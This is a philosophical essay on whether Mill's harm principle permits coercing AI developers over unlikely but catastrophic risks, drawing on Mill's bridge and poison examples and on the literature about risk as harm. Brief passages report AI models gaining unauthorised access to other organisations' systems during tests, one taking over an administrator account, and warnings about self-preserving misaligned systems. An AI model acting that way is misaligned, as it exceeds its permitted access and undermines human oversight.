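# Mill's harm principle and unlikely catastrophes from AI

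## What does the harm principle say, and why do unlikely catastrophes test it?

The harm principle holds that a society may use power over a competent adult, against that adult's will, only to prevent harm to other people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set it out in *On Liberty* (1859) and applied it to controversies of his day, including drink, gambling, prostitution and the sale of poisons. A century later, legal philosophers were still arguing about the principle in debates over homosexuality and pornography.

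Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence present a harder case. Their work probably won't cause mass death, but it might kill everyone. In October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". May a government that accepts Mill's principle coerce the people doing this work, and if so, how probable does the disaster have to be?

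### What the principle allows and forbids

Mill wrote that preventing harm to others is "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over people against their will. By power he meant both legal penalties and what he called "the moral coercion of public opinion". Coercion here means using force or the threat of a penalty to make someone act or refrain from acting, and it ranges from requiring them to disclose information to banning an activity outright. Persuasion is not coercion, and Mill was happy for society to reason with people, plead with them and warn them. A government therefore does not need to satisfy the harm principle to ask AI laboratories to slow down, but it does to fine them for refusing.

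The harm principle protects adults "in the maturity of their faculties". Mill excluded children and, notoriously, whole peoples he considered backward. AI developers are competent adults, so the principle fully protects them.

That protection rules out nearly all paternalism, which is coercing people for their own good. Mill thought that a person's own good, bodily or moral, was never enough to justify coercion. He argued that each adult cares most about his own welfare and knows his own circumstances best, and that when the public meddles in purely personal conduct "the odds are that it interferes wrongly". (He made one exception, which was that he would not let anyone sell himself into slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* counts this as paternalism on any fair reading.) Mill wanted to protect self-regarding conduct, which affects nobody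 but the person acting, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

Consent matters a great deal in the AI case. An engineer who thinks her own research might kill her is within her rights to continue, as far as her own life goes. An investor who reads the prospectus and buys the shares has accepted the chance of losing money. But a risk of human extinction also falls on bystanders, who neither create the risk nor have agreed to bear it, and they are nearly everyone alive. If the warnings have any merit, building advanced AI is not self-regarding conduct.

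### Why harm is not enough

At the start of his fifth chapter, Mill wrote that only "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. Harm to others, or the risk of it, is therefore necessary to justify coercion, but not sufficient.

Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, classes Mill's rule as a constraint on when lawmakers may coerce. Preventing harm is not enough to justify a law, which must also meet other conditions, such as being public and clear and respecting basic rights like privacy and free expression.

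Mill wrote that once someone's conduct damages the interests of others, "society has jurisdiction over it", and people may then discuss whether interfering would serve the general welfare. Society may still decide not to interfere, just as a court with jurisdiction over a case can find for the defendant. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry similarly distinguishes two claims. Weak sufficiency is the claim that harm to others is always a reason to regulate, though other reasons may outweigh it. Strong sufficiency is the claim that harm to others is always enough to justify regulation. Mill accepted only the weak claim, so his "one very simple principle" cannot decide by itself when to coerce. He weighed the competing reasons by utility, which he called "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions".

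Mill gives the example of competition. Whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession, or comes top in a competitive examination, gains at the expense of the losers, who have wasted their effort and may be badly off as a result. Yet Mill thought it better for everyone that people should pursue their aims without worrying about this sort of damage. Society gives the losers no right to be spared it, and steps in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

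Scholars disagree about why the losing competitor gets no protection. Some argue that he has suffered no harm in the relevant sense, because he had a right to compete fairly but no right to the job, and he accepted the chance of losing when he entered a fair market. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry recommends this reply to defenders of Mill, but finds Mill himself unclear. Others argue that he has suffered a real harm which society does better to leave alone. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to the philosopher Mark Tunick, takes this second view because Mill used the competitor to show that damage does not always justify interference, and the example could not show this if the competitor had suffered no damage. This seems the more natural reading of the text, although Mill's remark about the losers having no right gives some support to the first view.

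Endörfer argues in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* that anyone who wants to permit free exchange and keep the harm principle must either exempt many harms unrelated to markets as well, or treat market losses like other harms. In reply, *JS Mill and market harms* denies that Mill exempted market harms. On this account, the state may in principle interfere with markets to prevent such losses, but usually has good practical reasons not to.

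The harm principle depends on what counts as harm. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, points out that if every bad effect on another person qualifies, the principle protects hardly any liberty. He considers several narrower conceptions and finds that none yields a plausible version of the principle. His doubts are serious for laws on insult, competition or bad example, but they matter much less when the harm is death. A software firm that goes bankrupt because an AI company undercut it is like Mill's disappointed competitor, but a family killed in an engineered epidemic is not. The difficulty with AI therefore lies in the other part of Mill's phrase, the "probability of damage", rather than in deciding whether the feared outcome would be a harm.

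### Probability, severity and expected harm

The word "risk" can be confusing because it has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists two of them as the probability that an unwanted event will happen and the event's expectation value, which is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. Severity is how bad the event would be, and is commonly measured by the number of people it would kill. The expectation value is also called the expected harm.

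Drunk driving offers a simple example of expected harm. Suppose one drunken journey in 100,000 kills one person. The probability of a death on any single journey is 0.00001 and the severity is one death, so the expected harm is 0.00001 deaths. That is very small, but if drivers in some country make ten million such journeys a year, the total expected harm is 100 deaths a year.

People who agree on the facts can end up arguing because they confuse the two senses of risk. Someone who calls the risk of human extinction small may mean its probability, while someone who calls it enormous may have multiplied that same probability by the world's population.

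### Two ways an AI catastrophe could happen

An AI catastrophe is mass death or human extinction caused either by AI systems acting against human wishes or by people misusing them. The first is usually called loss of control. Anthropic told investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", whether through misalignment (a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers intended) or through a tendency to preserve themselves. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, said he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about far more capable successors, which AI systems would themselves help to build. On misuse, Ortutay (2026),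 in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, highlighted the risk of "bad actors" using AI models to build deadly weapons, and the company itself singled out biology as a field where misuse could do more damage than the cyberattacks already seen. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes regulation, makes a similar distinction between unintended consequences and intentional misuse in *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*. It complains that public debate dwells on the "Terminator scenarios" and neglects malicious users.

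Unlike loss of control, misuse raises the question of whether the harm principle lets society coerce one party to prevent harm by another. If a stranger uses a company's model to make a weapon, the stranger does the killing, but society might want to coerce the company to prevent it. Mill's phrase "to prevent harm to others" is ambiguous on this point. Some interpreters think society may coerce people only when their own conduct causes harm. Others think it may do so whenever coercion prevents harm, whoever would have caused it, and they can cite Mill's view that the law may compel people to testify in court or to save a life. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* also cites an 1868 letter in which Mill called for greater efforts against receivers of stolen goods, arguing that without them there could be no professional thieves. A middle position allows coercion of anyone whose conduct forms part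 of the chain of events leading to the harm, which would include a developer whose model helped to make the weapon. Only the narrowest reading, which confines interference to the immediate cause, would rule out coercing the developer, and that reading is hard to reconcile with the letter about stolen goods.

### Why ordinary cases hide the difficulty

Most drunk drives harm nobody, but the law forbids them all, and few people think Mill's principle rules this out. Laws apply to types of conduct, so legislators may have to ban every instance of a type even though many turn out harmless. Drunk driving is so common that its effects appear in police records every year. In the calculation above, it kills about 100 people annually and is practically certain to kill somebody. Someone who looks only at expected harm will therefore support a ban, and so will someone who rejects coercion unless the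 danger is likely enough. Because both theories support the ban, this case doesn't show how they differ.

An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, but there have been smaller incidents. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to take over an administrator's account. The company said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Researchers can learn something about how AI systems behave from such incidents, but they can't directly calculate the probability of human extinction from them. Extinction could also happen only once, so its probability remains in dispute.

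The harm, meanwhile, would be as severe as possible. About eight billion people are alive, so a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all would have an expected harm of 8,000 deaths, eighty times the yearly toll in the drunk-driving example. But in 999,999 cases out of a million, banning the project would save nobody from extinction, and would take away its builders' liberty and whatever good the project might have done.

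The law also can't rely on its usual remedy of letting people act, then punishing them or making them compensate their victims if they do damage. A drunk driver who kills someone can go to prison, and his insurer can compensate the victim's family. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. After an extinction, no one would be left to receive compensation or impose punishment. Coercion can help only if it comes beforehand, while people still disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

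Mill gave no figure for how probable a harm must be to justify coercion. His remarks on an unsafe bridge and on the sale of poisons are relevant but do not settle the question. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on his moral and political philosophy suggests that the required probability should presumably fall as the threatened harm grows. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the requirement can keep falling without limit, so that a large enough disaster would justify coercion even at one chance in a billion.

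On the expected-harm reading, a risk can justify coercion however improbable it is, provided its expected harm outweighs the drawbacks of preventing it. The threshold reading permits coercion only when the probability passes some minimum, however many lives are at stake. Both readings leave open who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Either those who would restrict AI developers must show that the danger is real, or the developers must show that their work is safe. A presumption of liberty, like the one Edwards finds in the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, would put the burden on those who want restrictions.

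## What did Mill himself say about risk?

Mill's best-known remarks about risk, in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, concern a man crossing a bridge. People on either side of the argument over AI could quote them, because Mill first says that an official may drag the man away from danger and soon afterwards says that the official may only warn him. But the man endangers only himself, so the passage can't settle what society may do about people who endanger everyone.

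### The unsafe bridge

Mill imagined a person attempting to cross a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe", with no time to warn him. A public officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill explained that liberty means doing what one desires, and this man "does not desire to fall into the river".

The officer in Mill's example knows that the bridge is unsafe, because someone has ascertained it, and he has no time to shout a warning, which would otherwise be enough. The man doesn't know about the danger and doesn't want to fall, so stopping him by force serves as a warning and doesn't overrule his judgement about how to live.

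Mill then altered the case so that there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief". Here, he argued, only the man himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. The man might be hurrying to a sick relative, or he might enjoy the thrill. Onlookers may warn him, but they may not stop him by force unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

By an "unsafe" bridge, Mill presumably meant one that is sure to collapse rather than one that merely might, since he went on to contrast it with a case where there is only a danger. He didn't discuss what to do when a bridge might collapse and there is no time to shout a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism considers a walker whom nobody can warn because he doesn't speak the language. Soft paternalists, who allow interference only to find out whether someone is acting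 voluntarily and knowledgeably, would let the officer hold this man back. Presumably they would also require the officer to let go if an interpreter explained the danger and the man still wanted to cross.

Szerletics writes in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that, on the orthodox view of Mill, ignorance can make a choice less than voluntary, and others may then step in. Szerletics objects that voluntariness comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. Feinberg let the required amount depend on how large and how likely the harm is. Mill made no such adjustment in his example of a person crossing an unsafe bridge, where he asked only whether the fall was certain.

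Both sides of the debate over AI regulation could misuse this passage. An opponent might argue from it that a catastrophe is only a danger, so governments may warn developers but not stop them. A supporter might answer that the officer seized the man before it was too late. But Mill let the officer seize the man because the man didn't know the bridge was unsafe, whereas AI developers know about the danger well enough to describe it to their investors. And Mill told onlookers to leave the informed man alone because nobody else would fall, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm other people.

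### When other people would fall too

Suppose instead that a carter wants to drive an overloaded wagon across the bridge while a family sits in a boat underneath. He is still the best judge of what the delivery is worth to him, but not of whether it is worth risking the family's lives, so Mill's reason for deferring to him no longer applies. It doesn't apply to AI developers either. They may find the money, the scientific interest or the hope of curing diseases a sufficient motive for risking their own lives, but this doesn't entitle them to decide for bystanders.

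Mill's requirement that the danger be ascertained only partly applies when other people are at risk. Certainty can't be the standard then, because Mill accepted "probability of damage" to others as a possible ground for interference. He also allowed officials and private citizens to stop a person who is "evidently preparing to commit a crime", although that person might still not go through with it. Requiring certainty would rule out even laws against drunk driving. But interference still requires evidence. Just as the officer in Mill's bridge example has to know something about the bridge, those who would restrain AI developers have to know something about AI.

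Whether there is time for a warning also matters less when the threat is extinction. Mill preferred a warning wherever one was possible, because the man on the bridge could act on it. The family in the boat could also row away if somebody shouted. But people threatened with extinction can't escape, so even an early warning doesn't protect them. Warning the developers helps only if they choose to stop.

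For a government, then, the important question about time is whether it can learn more before the harm becomes unavoidable. An officer with only seconds to act can't send for an engineer, but a legislature usually has time to consult experts, so it has less excuse for acting on a hunch. Acting on one would be easier to excuse if AI advanced so fast that the harm was likely to occur before an investigation could finish.

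### Could humanity be the traveller?

Someone might object that the boat is the wrong comparison. Most people could both gain and lose from advanced AI, so perhaps humanity as a whole is like the man on the bridge and should judge whether the crossing is worth the risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances.

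Even if Bostrom's calculations are right, good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate without the patient's consent. Mill allowed any number of people to arrange by mutual agreement whatever concerns them jointly, provided it concerns "no persons but themselves". He saw no difficulty in this so long as "the will of all the persons implicated" stays the same. In his fourth chapter he added that those concerned must be adults with an ordinary amount of understanding. The world's eight billion people have not agreed to risk extinction, and many of them are children, who can't, so humanity does not count as a single traveller by Mill's standard.

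A majority vote to accept the risk from AI would not put the public in the position of Mill's traveller, who chooses to cross an unsafe bridge, because the outvoted minority would not have consented. The vote might still matter. The harm principle permits coercion but never requires it, so a well-informed public could let AI developers proceed without violating it. Mill also trusted majorities more on such questions than on private morals, because people voting on a danger to themselves are judging their own interests. But the same public could vote to stop the work, so the comparison with the traveller gives developers no right to decide alone.

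The lack of consent is a better objection to treating humanity as the traveller than the fact that nobody could take back an agreement to risk extinction. Mill did refuse to enforce contracts of slavery, partly because a slave who stays with his master no longer shows, by staying, that he wants to. But a man who falls from a bridge can't change his mind either, and Mill let him cross. Glod worries, in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, that the argument about slavery would also justify restricting drug abuse and other choices that destroy a person's power to choose.

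### A "definite risk of damage"

Mill wrote about risks to others, mostly in his less quotable passages. In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, he wrote that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" and becomes a matter for morality or law whenever it causes "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. *Place of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion in On Liberty* takes these words as the meaning of "harm" in Mill's principle.

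It is less clear what Mill meant by "definite". The surrounding argument suggests that a risk is definite when one can say who might suffer and what might happen to them. Mill was contrasting definite risks with what he called "contingent" or "constructive" injury, such as the loss society suffers when a man drinks away talents that might have been useful to it. Such a man breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person but himself, and Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience. On this interpretation, the risk of an AI catastrophe would easily count as definite, since the victims would be living people and the harm would be their deaths. But "definite" could also mean that a risk is well established, or that it is not too small. Someone who thinks the evidence for the danger is flimsy could therefore reasonably deny that the risk is definite.

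Mill would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier or a policeman for being drunk on duty, even if no damage resulted. His reasons are the risk to the public and the breach of a duty that came with the job. AI developers hold no comparable office, so the example fits them less well, unless a law has first given them a duty of care.

Mill relied on a person's history when he discussed violent drunks. He thought ordinary drunkenness was no business of the law, but he would have placed a special restriction on anyone convicted of violence while drunk. If the police found such a person drunk again, he would face a penalty even if he had hurt no one, and if he committed another offence while drunk, his punishment would be heavier. Mill wrote that for such a person, getting drunk is itself "a crime against others".

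A single conviction for drunken violence doesn't show that a man will probably become violent the next time he drinks; he might do so one time in ten. Mill was therefore willing to punish conduct that would probably turn out harmless. Yet he would not restrict drinkers in general, although some were bound to commit a first assault, because he wanted evidence about the particular person.

Glod suggests drunk driving as the modern counterpart, but drunk-driving law goes further than Mill did with drink. It applies even to drivers with clean records, because driving drunk is dangerous whoever does it. Restrictions on AI meant to prevent human extinction would also have to apply to people with clean records, because a rule that required someone to have already caused extinction would never apply.

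Mill sometimes accepted severe coercion on the basis of a forecast, without a record of past harm. As Glod recounts, he called it a moral crime to have a child without "a fair prospect" of being able to feed and educate it, and he thought the state could refuse marriage to couples who couldn't afford children. Such a policy could restrain people who would never have neglected a child.

### Poisons, labels and registers

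Mill's discussion of poisons is more useful for thinking about AI, because it deals with a product that most buyers want for good reasons and a few want for murder. If people used poison only to kill each other, Mill wrote, it would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too.

A ban on arsenic would have affected many people. According to Bartrip (1992), in *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*, Victorians put it in fly-paper, medicines, wallpaper and children's toys, and farmers used four pounds of it to dip a hundred sheep. It was very cheap and had no colour, smell or taste. Coroners in England and Wales recorded 540 deaths from poisoning in 1837 and 1838, of which 185 involved arsenic, and the count was incomplete. Accidents seem to have been a greater danger than murder. From 1839 to 1849, courts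 in the United Kingdom tried 239 people for murder or attempted murder by poison of any kind, or about 22 a year.

Mill wanted precautions that would leave honest buyers alone. He accepted compulsory labels stating that a drug was dangerous, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that he has bought a poison. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. To guard against murderers, he proposed what Jeremy Bentham had called "preappointed evidence", which the law requires people to create in advance in case of a later dispute, such as the signatures and witnesses for a contract. The seller of a poison would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness.

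Such a scheme would keep poison easy to buy but make it much harder to use for murder without being caught. Mill was willing to impose this small burden on every customer although very few sales can have led to a killing, even allowing for poisoners who escaped detection. He evidently did not think a risk had to be high before the law could require anything.

Mill had been less accommodating in May 1851, when he wrote to the Home Secretary about a bill on the sale of arsenic then before Parliament. He protested against a clause that discriminated against women buyers, and added that the bill's restrictions would treat everyone outside the government as children even if they applied equally to both sexes. Parliament dropped the discrimination and passed the bill. As Bartrip describes it, the new law required a register signed by buyer and seller, a witness if the seller didn't know the buyer,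 and usually soot or indigo to colour small quantities. So sellers of arsenic already had to keep a register when Mill recommended one in 1859.

The Act did not work very well. The toxicologist Alfred Swaine Taylor investigated the arsenic trade about twelve years after it passed and called the Act "a dead letter" for public safety. Village shopkeepers were still selling uncoloured arsenic to people with flimsy excuses. Bartrip sees little reason to think the Act had much effect on the number of poisonings. It also did not cover commercial users, and although police could use a register to find out who had bought poison, a register could not protect people who ate it by accident. In Bradford in 1858, a confectioner wanted plaster of Paris as a cheap filler for peppermints, but a druggist's assistant supplied arsenic by mistake. About 200 people fell ill and 20 died.

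Like arsenic, AI models have many useful purposes, and modern laws that make developers disclose dangers somewhat resemble Mill's labels. Records of who used a model, and for what, might deter a person from using it to make a weapon if he feared being caught, but not if he expected to die in the attack. A register also helps the police after a crime, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe that would leave no one to investigate.

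Mill objected to restricting the sale of poisons because he thought it infringed the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's. He regarded trade as "a social act", which society may in principle regulate, and he supported free trade because it gave people cheaper and better goods. An AI company that objects to a limit on what it may sell could therefore appeal to its customers' liberty or to the benefits of competition, but not to a right to sell whatever it likes.

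### The warning about preventive power

Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crimes and accidents, but he thought this power "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty," than the power to punish. He argued that almost any legitimate freedom can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier to commit.

Mill's word "fairly" implies that officials can abuse this power without lying. Kitchen knives really do make stabbings easier. A language model that helps students with chemistry may also give a poisoner some help, and faster computers aid dangerous AI research along with every other kind. A government that could forbid anything that added to the risk of catastrophe would have grounds to control most of the computer industry. Mill's warning is a good reason to make officials specify which conduct is dangerous and how it could lead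 to the harm.

Glod extends the warning by arguing that stopping people on the remotest chance that they will do harm would probably be worse than leaving them alone, because what they do is more likely to be harmless or useful. This argument is convincing for everyday conduct but less so when the harm is extinction, because it accounts for how likely the bad outcome is but not how bad. A project with a 99.9 per cent chance of doing good and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is very likely to turn out well, but its expected harm is eight million deaths.

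Mill's comparison also assumes that punishment is available as the safer alternative, which it would not be after an extinction. Preventive power would be no less open to abuse in such a case, but a government could not hold back from using it and rely on punishment instead.

### What Mill left undecided

Mill's examples of the poison register and the violent drunk suggest that he wanted stronger evidence for heavier coercion. He would have sellers ask every buyer of poison for a name, address and purpose because of a tiny chance of murder, but he would penalise a man simply for getting drunk only if the man had already been convicted of drunken violence. Mill did not turn this into a rule. He wrote of "probability", a "definite risk" and a person "evidently" preparing a crime, but gave no figure for any of them.

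Mill also did not explain how far a greater harm can make up for a lower probability. The poisoner and the violent drunk each threaten one person or a few. He never asked whether a shopkeeper should sell a poison that could kill a whole city on the same terms as arsenic, or whether a one-in-a-million chance of losing the city would justify banning the poison. His appeal to the general welfare suits the expected-harm reading, since people can weigh what they might lose against what they would give up to prevent the loss. Words such as "definite" and "evidently" fit the threshold reading more easily, and none of his examples required him to choose between the two.

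## When does exposing people to a risk count as harming them?

Suppose a company builds an AI system that might escape its control and kill everyone, but nothing goes wrong. The directors could say afterwards that they harmed nobody, so Mill's principle never entitled anyone to stop them. If a terrorist had used the system to make a weapon and killed people, the directors could have said that the terrorist was responsible for the deaths. They might also say that the public accepted the risk by buying the product and electing governments that allowed it. If any of these defences worked, the harm principle would not cover some or all of the company's conduct, however large the risk.

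### Is a risk that comes to nothing a harm?

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman asleep in her room. Her housemate comes in, points a gun at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The chamber is empty, and the housemate never plays again. Bowen calls this "pure risk imposition", a term he takes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. If the woman hears about it the next morning, she may be frightened, buy a lock or move out, and those are ordinary harms. If she never hears about it, almost everyone still thinks the housemate has done something seriously wrong, but it is unclear whether the housemate has also harmed her.

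Those who think that exposing someone to a risk harms them usually start from Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to someone's interests. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one leaves them worse off even if the feared event never happens. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks the victim loses safe options. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, whether or not anyone steps on it. Oberdiek holds that people need enough worthwhile options to run their own lives, so a risk can reduce their autonomy without physically injuring them.

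Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, finds it odd to say that attempted murder harms the victim by taking away his options. A man who learns that a bullet has just missed him complains that somebody tried to kill him, not that he lost the option of stepping to the left. Placani thinks the gunman harms him by treating him as a target, which sets back his interest in dignity. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd objects that it is circular to call a risk of harm a harm, but Placani answers that the insult to the man's dignity and the wound the gunman hoped to inflict are different harms.

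Placani's argument about dignity covers only risks that someone imposes in order to cause harm. She says reckless or negligent risks may damage dignity too, but she doesn't work out which ones do. AI developers aren't trying to kill anybody, so her argument doesn't cover the risks they create. Bystanders might still feel that developers had gambled with lives that weren't theirs to risk, but supporting that complaint would take an argument about recklessness that Placani doesn't give.

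Bowen rejects all three accounts. Against Finkelstein, he argues that people normally want to avoid a risk only because they want to avoid what it might lead to. He compares this to a man wanting snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows and he never skis, the snow has done him no good, even though he wanted it. Likewise, if the gun doesn't fire, the sleeping woman has lost nothing, even though she wanted to be free of the risk.

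Bowen replies to Oberdiek that the woman is asleep and isn't choosing anything, so it is hard to say which option she has lost. Babies have no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette with a baby is plainly wrong. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that once the revolver has failed to fire, the victim has all the options she had before. Another Jotwell contributor compares a gun that will kill a man only if he stays in his chair with a device that will kill him only if he moves. The device removes every option but one, so it seems to be the graver threat under Oberdiek's theory. But if the man plans to stay where he is, the gun is much more likely to kill him.

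Bowen thinks Placani has the explanation backwards when she says that exposing people to danger is wrong because it is disrespectful. In Bowen's view, it is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't be what makes it wrong.

He also has an argument against any view that counts risk as a harm. Suppose somebody exposes Alice to a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock and Ben to a 25 per cent chance of the same shock, and both of them get it. If the shock does 100 units of harm, and a risk does harm in proportion to its probability, Alice has suffered 150 units in total and Ben 125. Most people would say that they have suffered equally. Finkelstein's solution is that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so that both totals are 100. But the risk alone would have done Alice 50 units of harm and Ben 25, so the same shock must have made Alice only 50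 units worse off and Ben 75.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe asks how a mere probability could affect anyone's interests. In one example, a woman aims a revolver at a man on a park bench and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet, but the bullet is actually a blank. The one-in-six chance exists only in her mind, and Rowe argues that something in her mind can't set back the man's interests.

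In another example, the danger is real because the woman has rigged a twenty-ball lottery machine to fire a loaded gun at the man if number 13 comes out. Rowe asks when the harm begins. There is no risk before she starts the machine, and once a ball has dropped, the outcome is settled. While the balls are tumbling, someone who could predict the draw perfectly might know that 13 won't come out. A guardian of the man's interests who learned this would pay nothing to have the machine stopped. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do the man no harm.

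Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the relevant probability is the one an ideal reasoner would assign after learning as much as anyone could about the facts. Like the temperature, this probability doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Hot weather can make it unsafe to go running even if the runner doesn't know how hot it is. If a perfect predictor could rule out number 13, the man was never at risk. If nobody could rule it out, he was at risk from the moment the woman pressed the button, and his guardian would have good reason to pay.

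This answers Rowe's examples but not Bowen's argument about the electric shocks. It would also be hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows what an ideally informed reasoner would think of a new system's chances of killing everyone. If that reasoner would put the chance at zero, the developers would have harmed nobody, however reckless they had been. Rowe makes a similar complaint about objective accounts of risk in general: people usually can't tell whether they are imposing a risk. On balance, the critics seem right that imposing a risk is usually not a harm if the bad outcome never happens, though neither Bowen nor Rowe thinks this excuses the person who imposes it.

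### Preventing harm without waiting for it

The directors' claim to have harmed nobody would protect them only if society may not restrict conduct unless it actually does harm. Bowen attributes roughly this view to Mill, and contrasts it with Feinberg's view that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. But Mill wrote that the purpose of using power over people is "to prevent harm to others", and a ban on Russian roulette does prevent harm. If 600 people play it on their sleeping housemates, each with one bullet in six chambers, about 100 housemates will die. A law that stops all 600 saves about 100 lives, and its supporters can defend it without claiming that the other 500 players would have hurt anyone.

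A government that stops a single AI project can't appeal to averages in this way, and it will probably never learn whether it saved anybody. The same is true of someone who snatches the revolver before the housemate can pull the trigger, yet few people would tell him to wait. The harm principle can allow these interventions only if preventing harm includes reducing the chance of it. Mill's reference to "probability of damage" suggests that he thought it did.

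AI developers have no plan to kill anyone, but that doesn't seem to put them outside Mill's harm principle. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the conduct society wants to deter must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else". "Calculated to" suggests a deliberate plan to a modern reader, but the Victorians also used it to mean "likely to". Mill was also willing to punish a soldier for being drunk on duty, though the soldier plans no harm.

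Whether risk is a harm still matters for lawsuits. Rowe notes that many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed, although the philosopher David McCarthy disagrees. If only harm calls for compensation and risk is not a harm, bystanders who survived a reckless AI project unhurt could not claim damages for the danger. The developers would then have less reason to be careful, unless the law restrained them in advance.

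### When somebody else does the killing

The harm-causation reading of Mill, which D. G. Brown proposed in 1972, allows society to coerce people only if their own conduct causes harm to others. Taken strictly, it would forbid punishing a drunk driver who got home safely, so a sensible version also covers types of conduct that tend to cause harm.

The general-prevention reading lets society coerce people whenever this prevents harm, no matter who would have caused it. Lyons (1979), in *Liberty and Harm to Others*, interpreted the principle mainly through Mill's applications of it. Mill would enforce duties to testify and to save lives, which fit this reading well because a witness who keeps quiet doesn't cause the crime in the usual sense, and a passer-by who ignores a drowning child doesn't cause the drowning. But Mill also wrote that people can cause evil by "inaction", which would make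 these cases fit the harm-causation reading too. He added that making people answer for evils they fail to prevent should be the exception, for cases "clear enough and grave enough" to justify it.

Mark Tunick has recently defended a stricter version of the harm-causation reading, on which society may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, roughly the last person whose free choice led to it. His main evidence is Mill's 1871 testimony to a Royal Commission about the Contagious Diseases Acts, which tried to control sexually transmitted disease by restricting prostitutes. Mill objected that it was the male clients who passed infections on to innocent people, and Tunick infers that Mill would have allowed the state to coerce only the men.

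*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* answers that Mill did not rule out coercing the women. He told the commission that if there had to be medical examinations, they "should be applied to men as well as women", or else to the men rather than the women. He put the men first for other reasons. He thought the examinations were far more degrading for women, and he worried that the state would seem to approve of prostitution. This is a convincing reply to Tunick, but it doesn't prove Lyons right, because the prostitutes were still part of the chain of events that spread the disease.

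Only Tunick's strict version would excuse a company whose model helps a stranger to build a weapon. The excuse would be even weaker if the company's staff noticed a customer asking how to spread a pathogen and did nothing. Mill thought the law could require people to step in to "protect the defenceless against ill-usage", and a mass poisoning is certainly grave enough to justify such a requirement. The case may not be clear enough, though, if the staff have seen only a few ambiguous questions about microbiology.

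Mill wanted complete freedom to discuss any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, even the doctrine that it is right to kill a tyrant. A model that helps a customer to cultivate a virus isn't expressing an ethical conviction, so this freedom doesn't cover it, even if the company objects that the model only gives out information, as a book does. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* recounts that Mill would allow punishment for instigating a tyrant's killing only if somebody then acted and there was "a probable connexion" between the instigation and the act. Under such a rule, the company could be punished only after somebody had acted, which would be too late if the act started a pandemic.

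The general-prevention reading has the opposite fault because it could justify coercing too many people. For example, forcing a utility to stop supplying the data centre with electricity, or a university to stop training engineers, might slow dangerous work, and nothing in the reading itself forbids this. To protect the utility and the university, its defenders have to rely on other considerations, such as the drawbacks of interfering with them and the availability of better targets.

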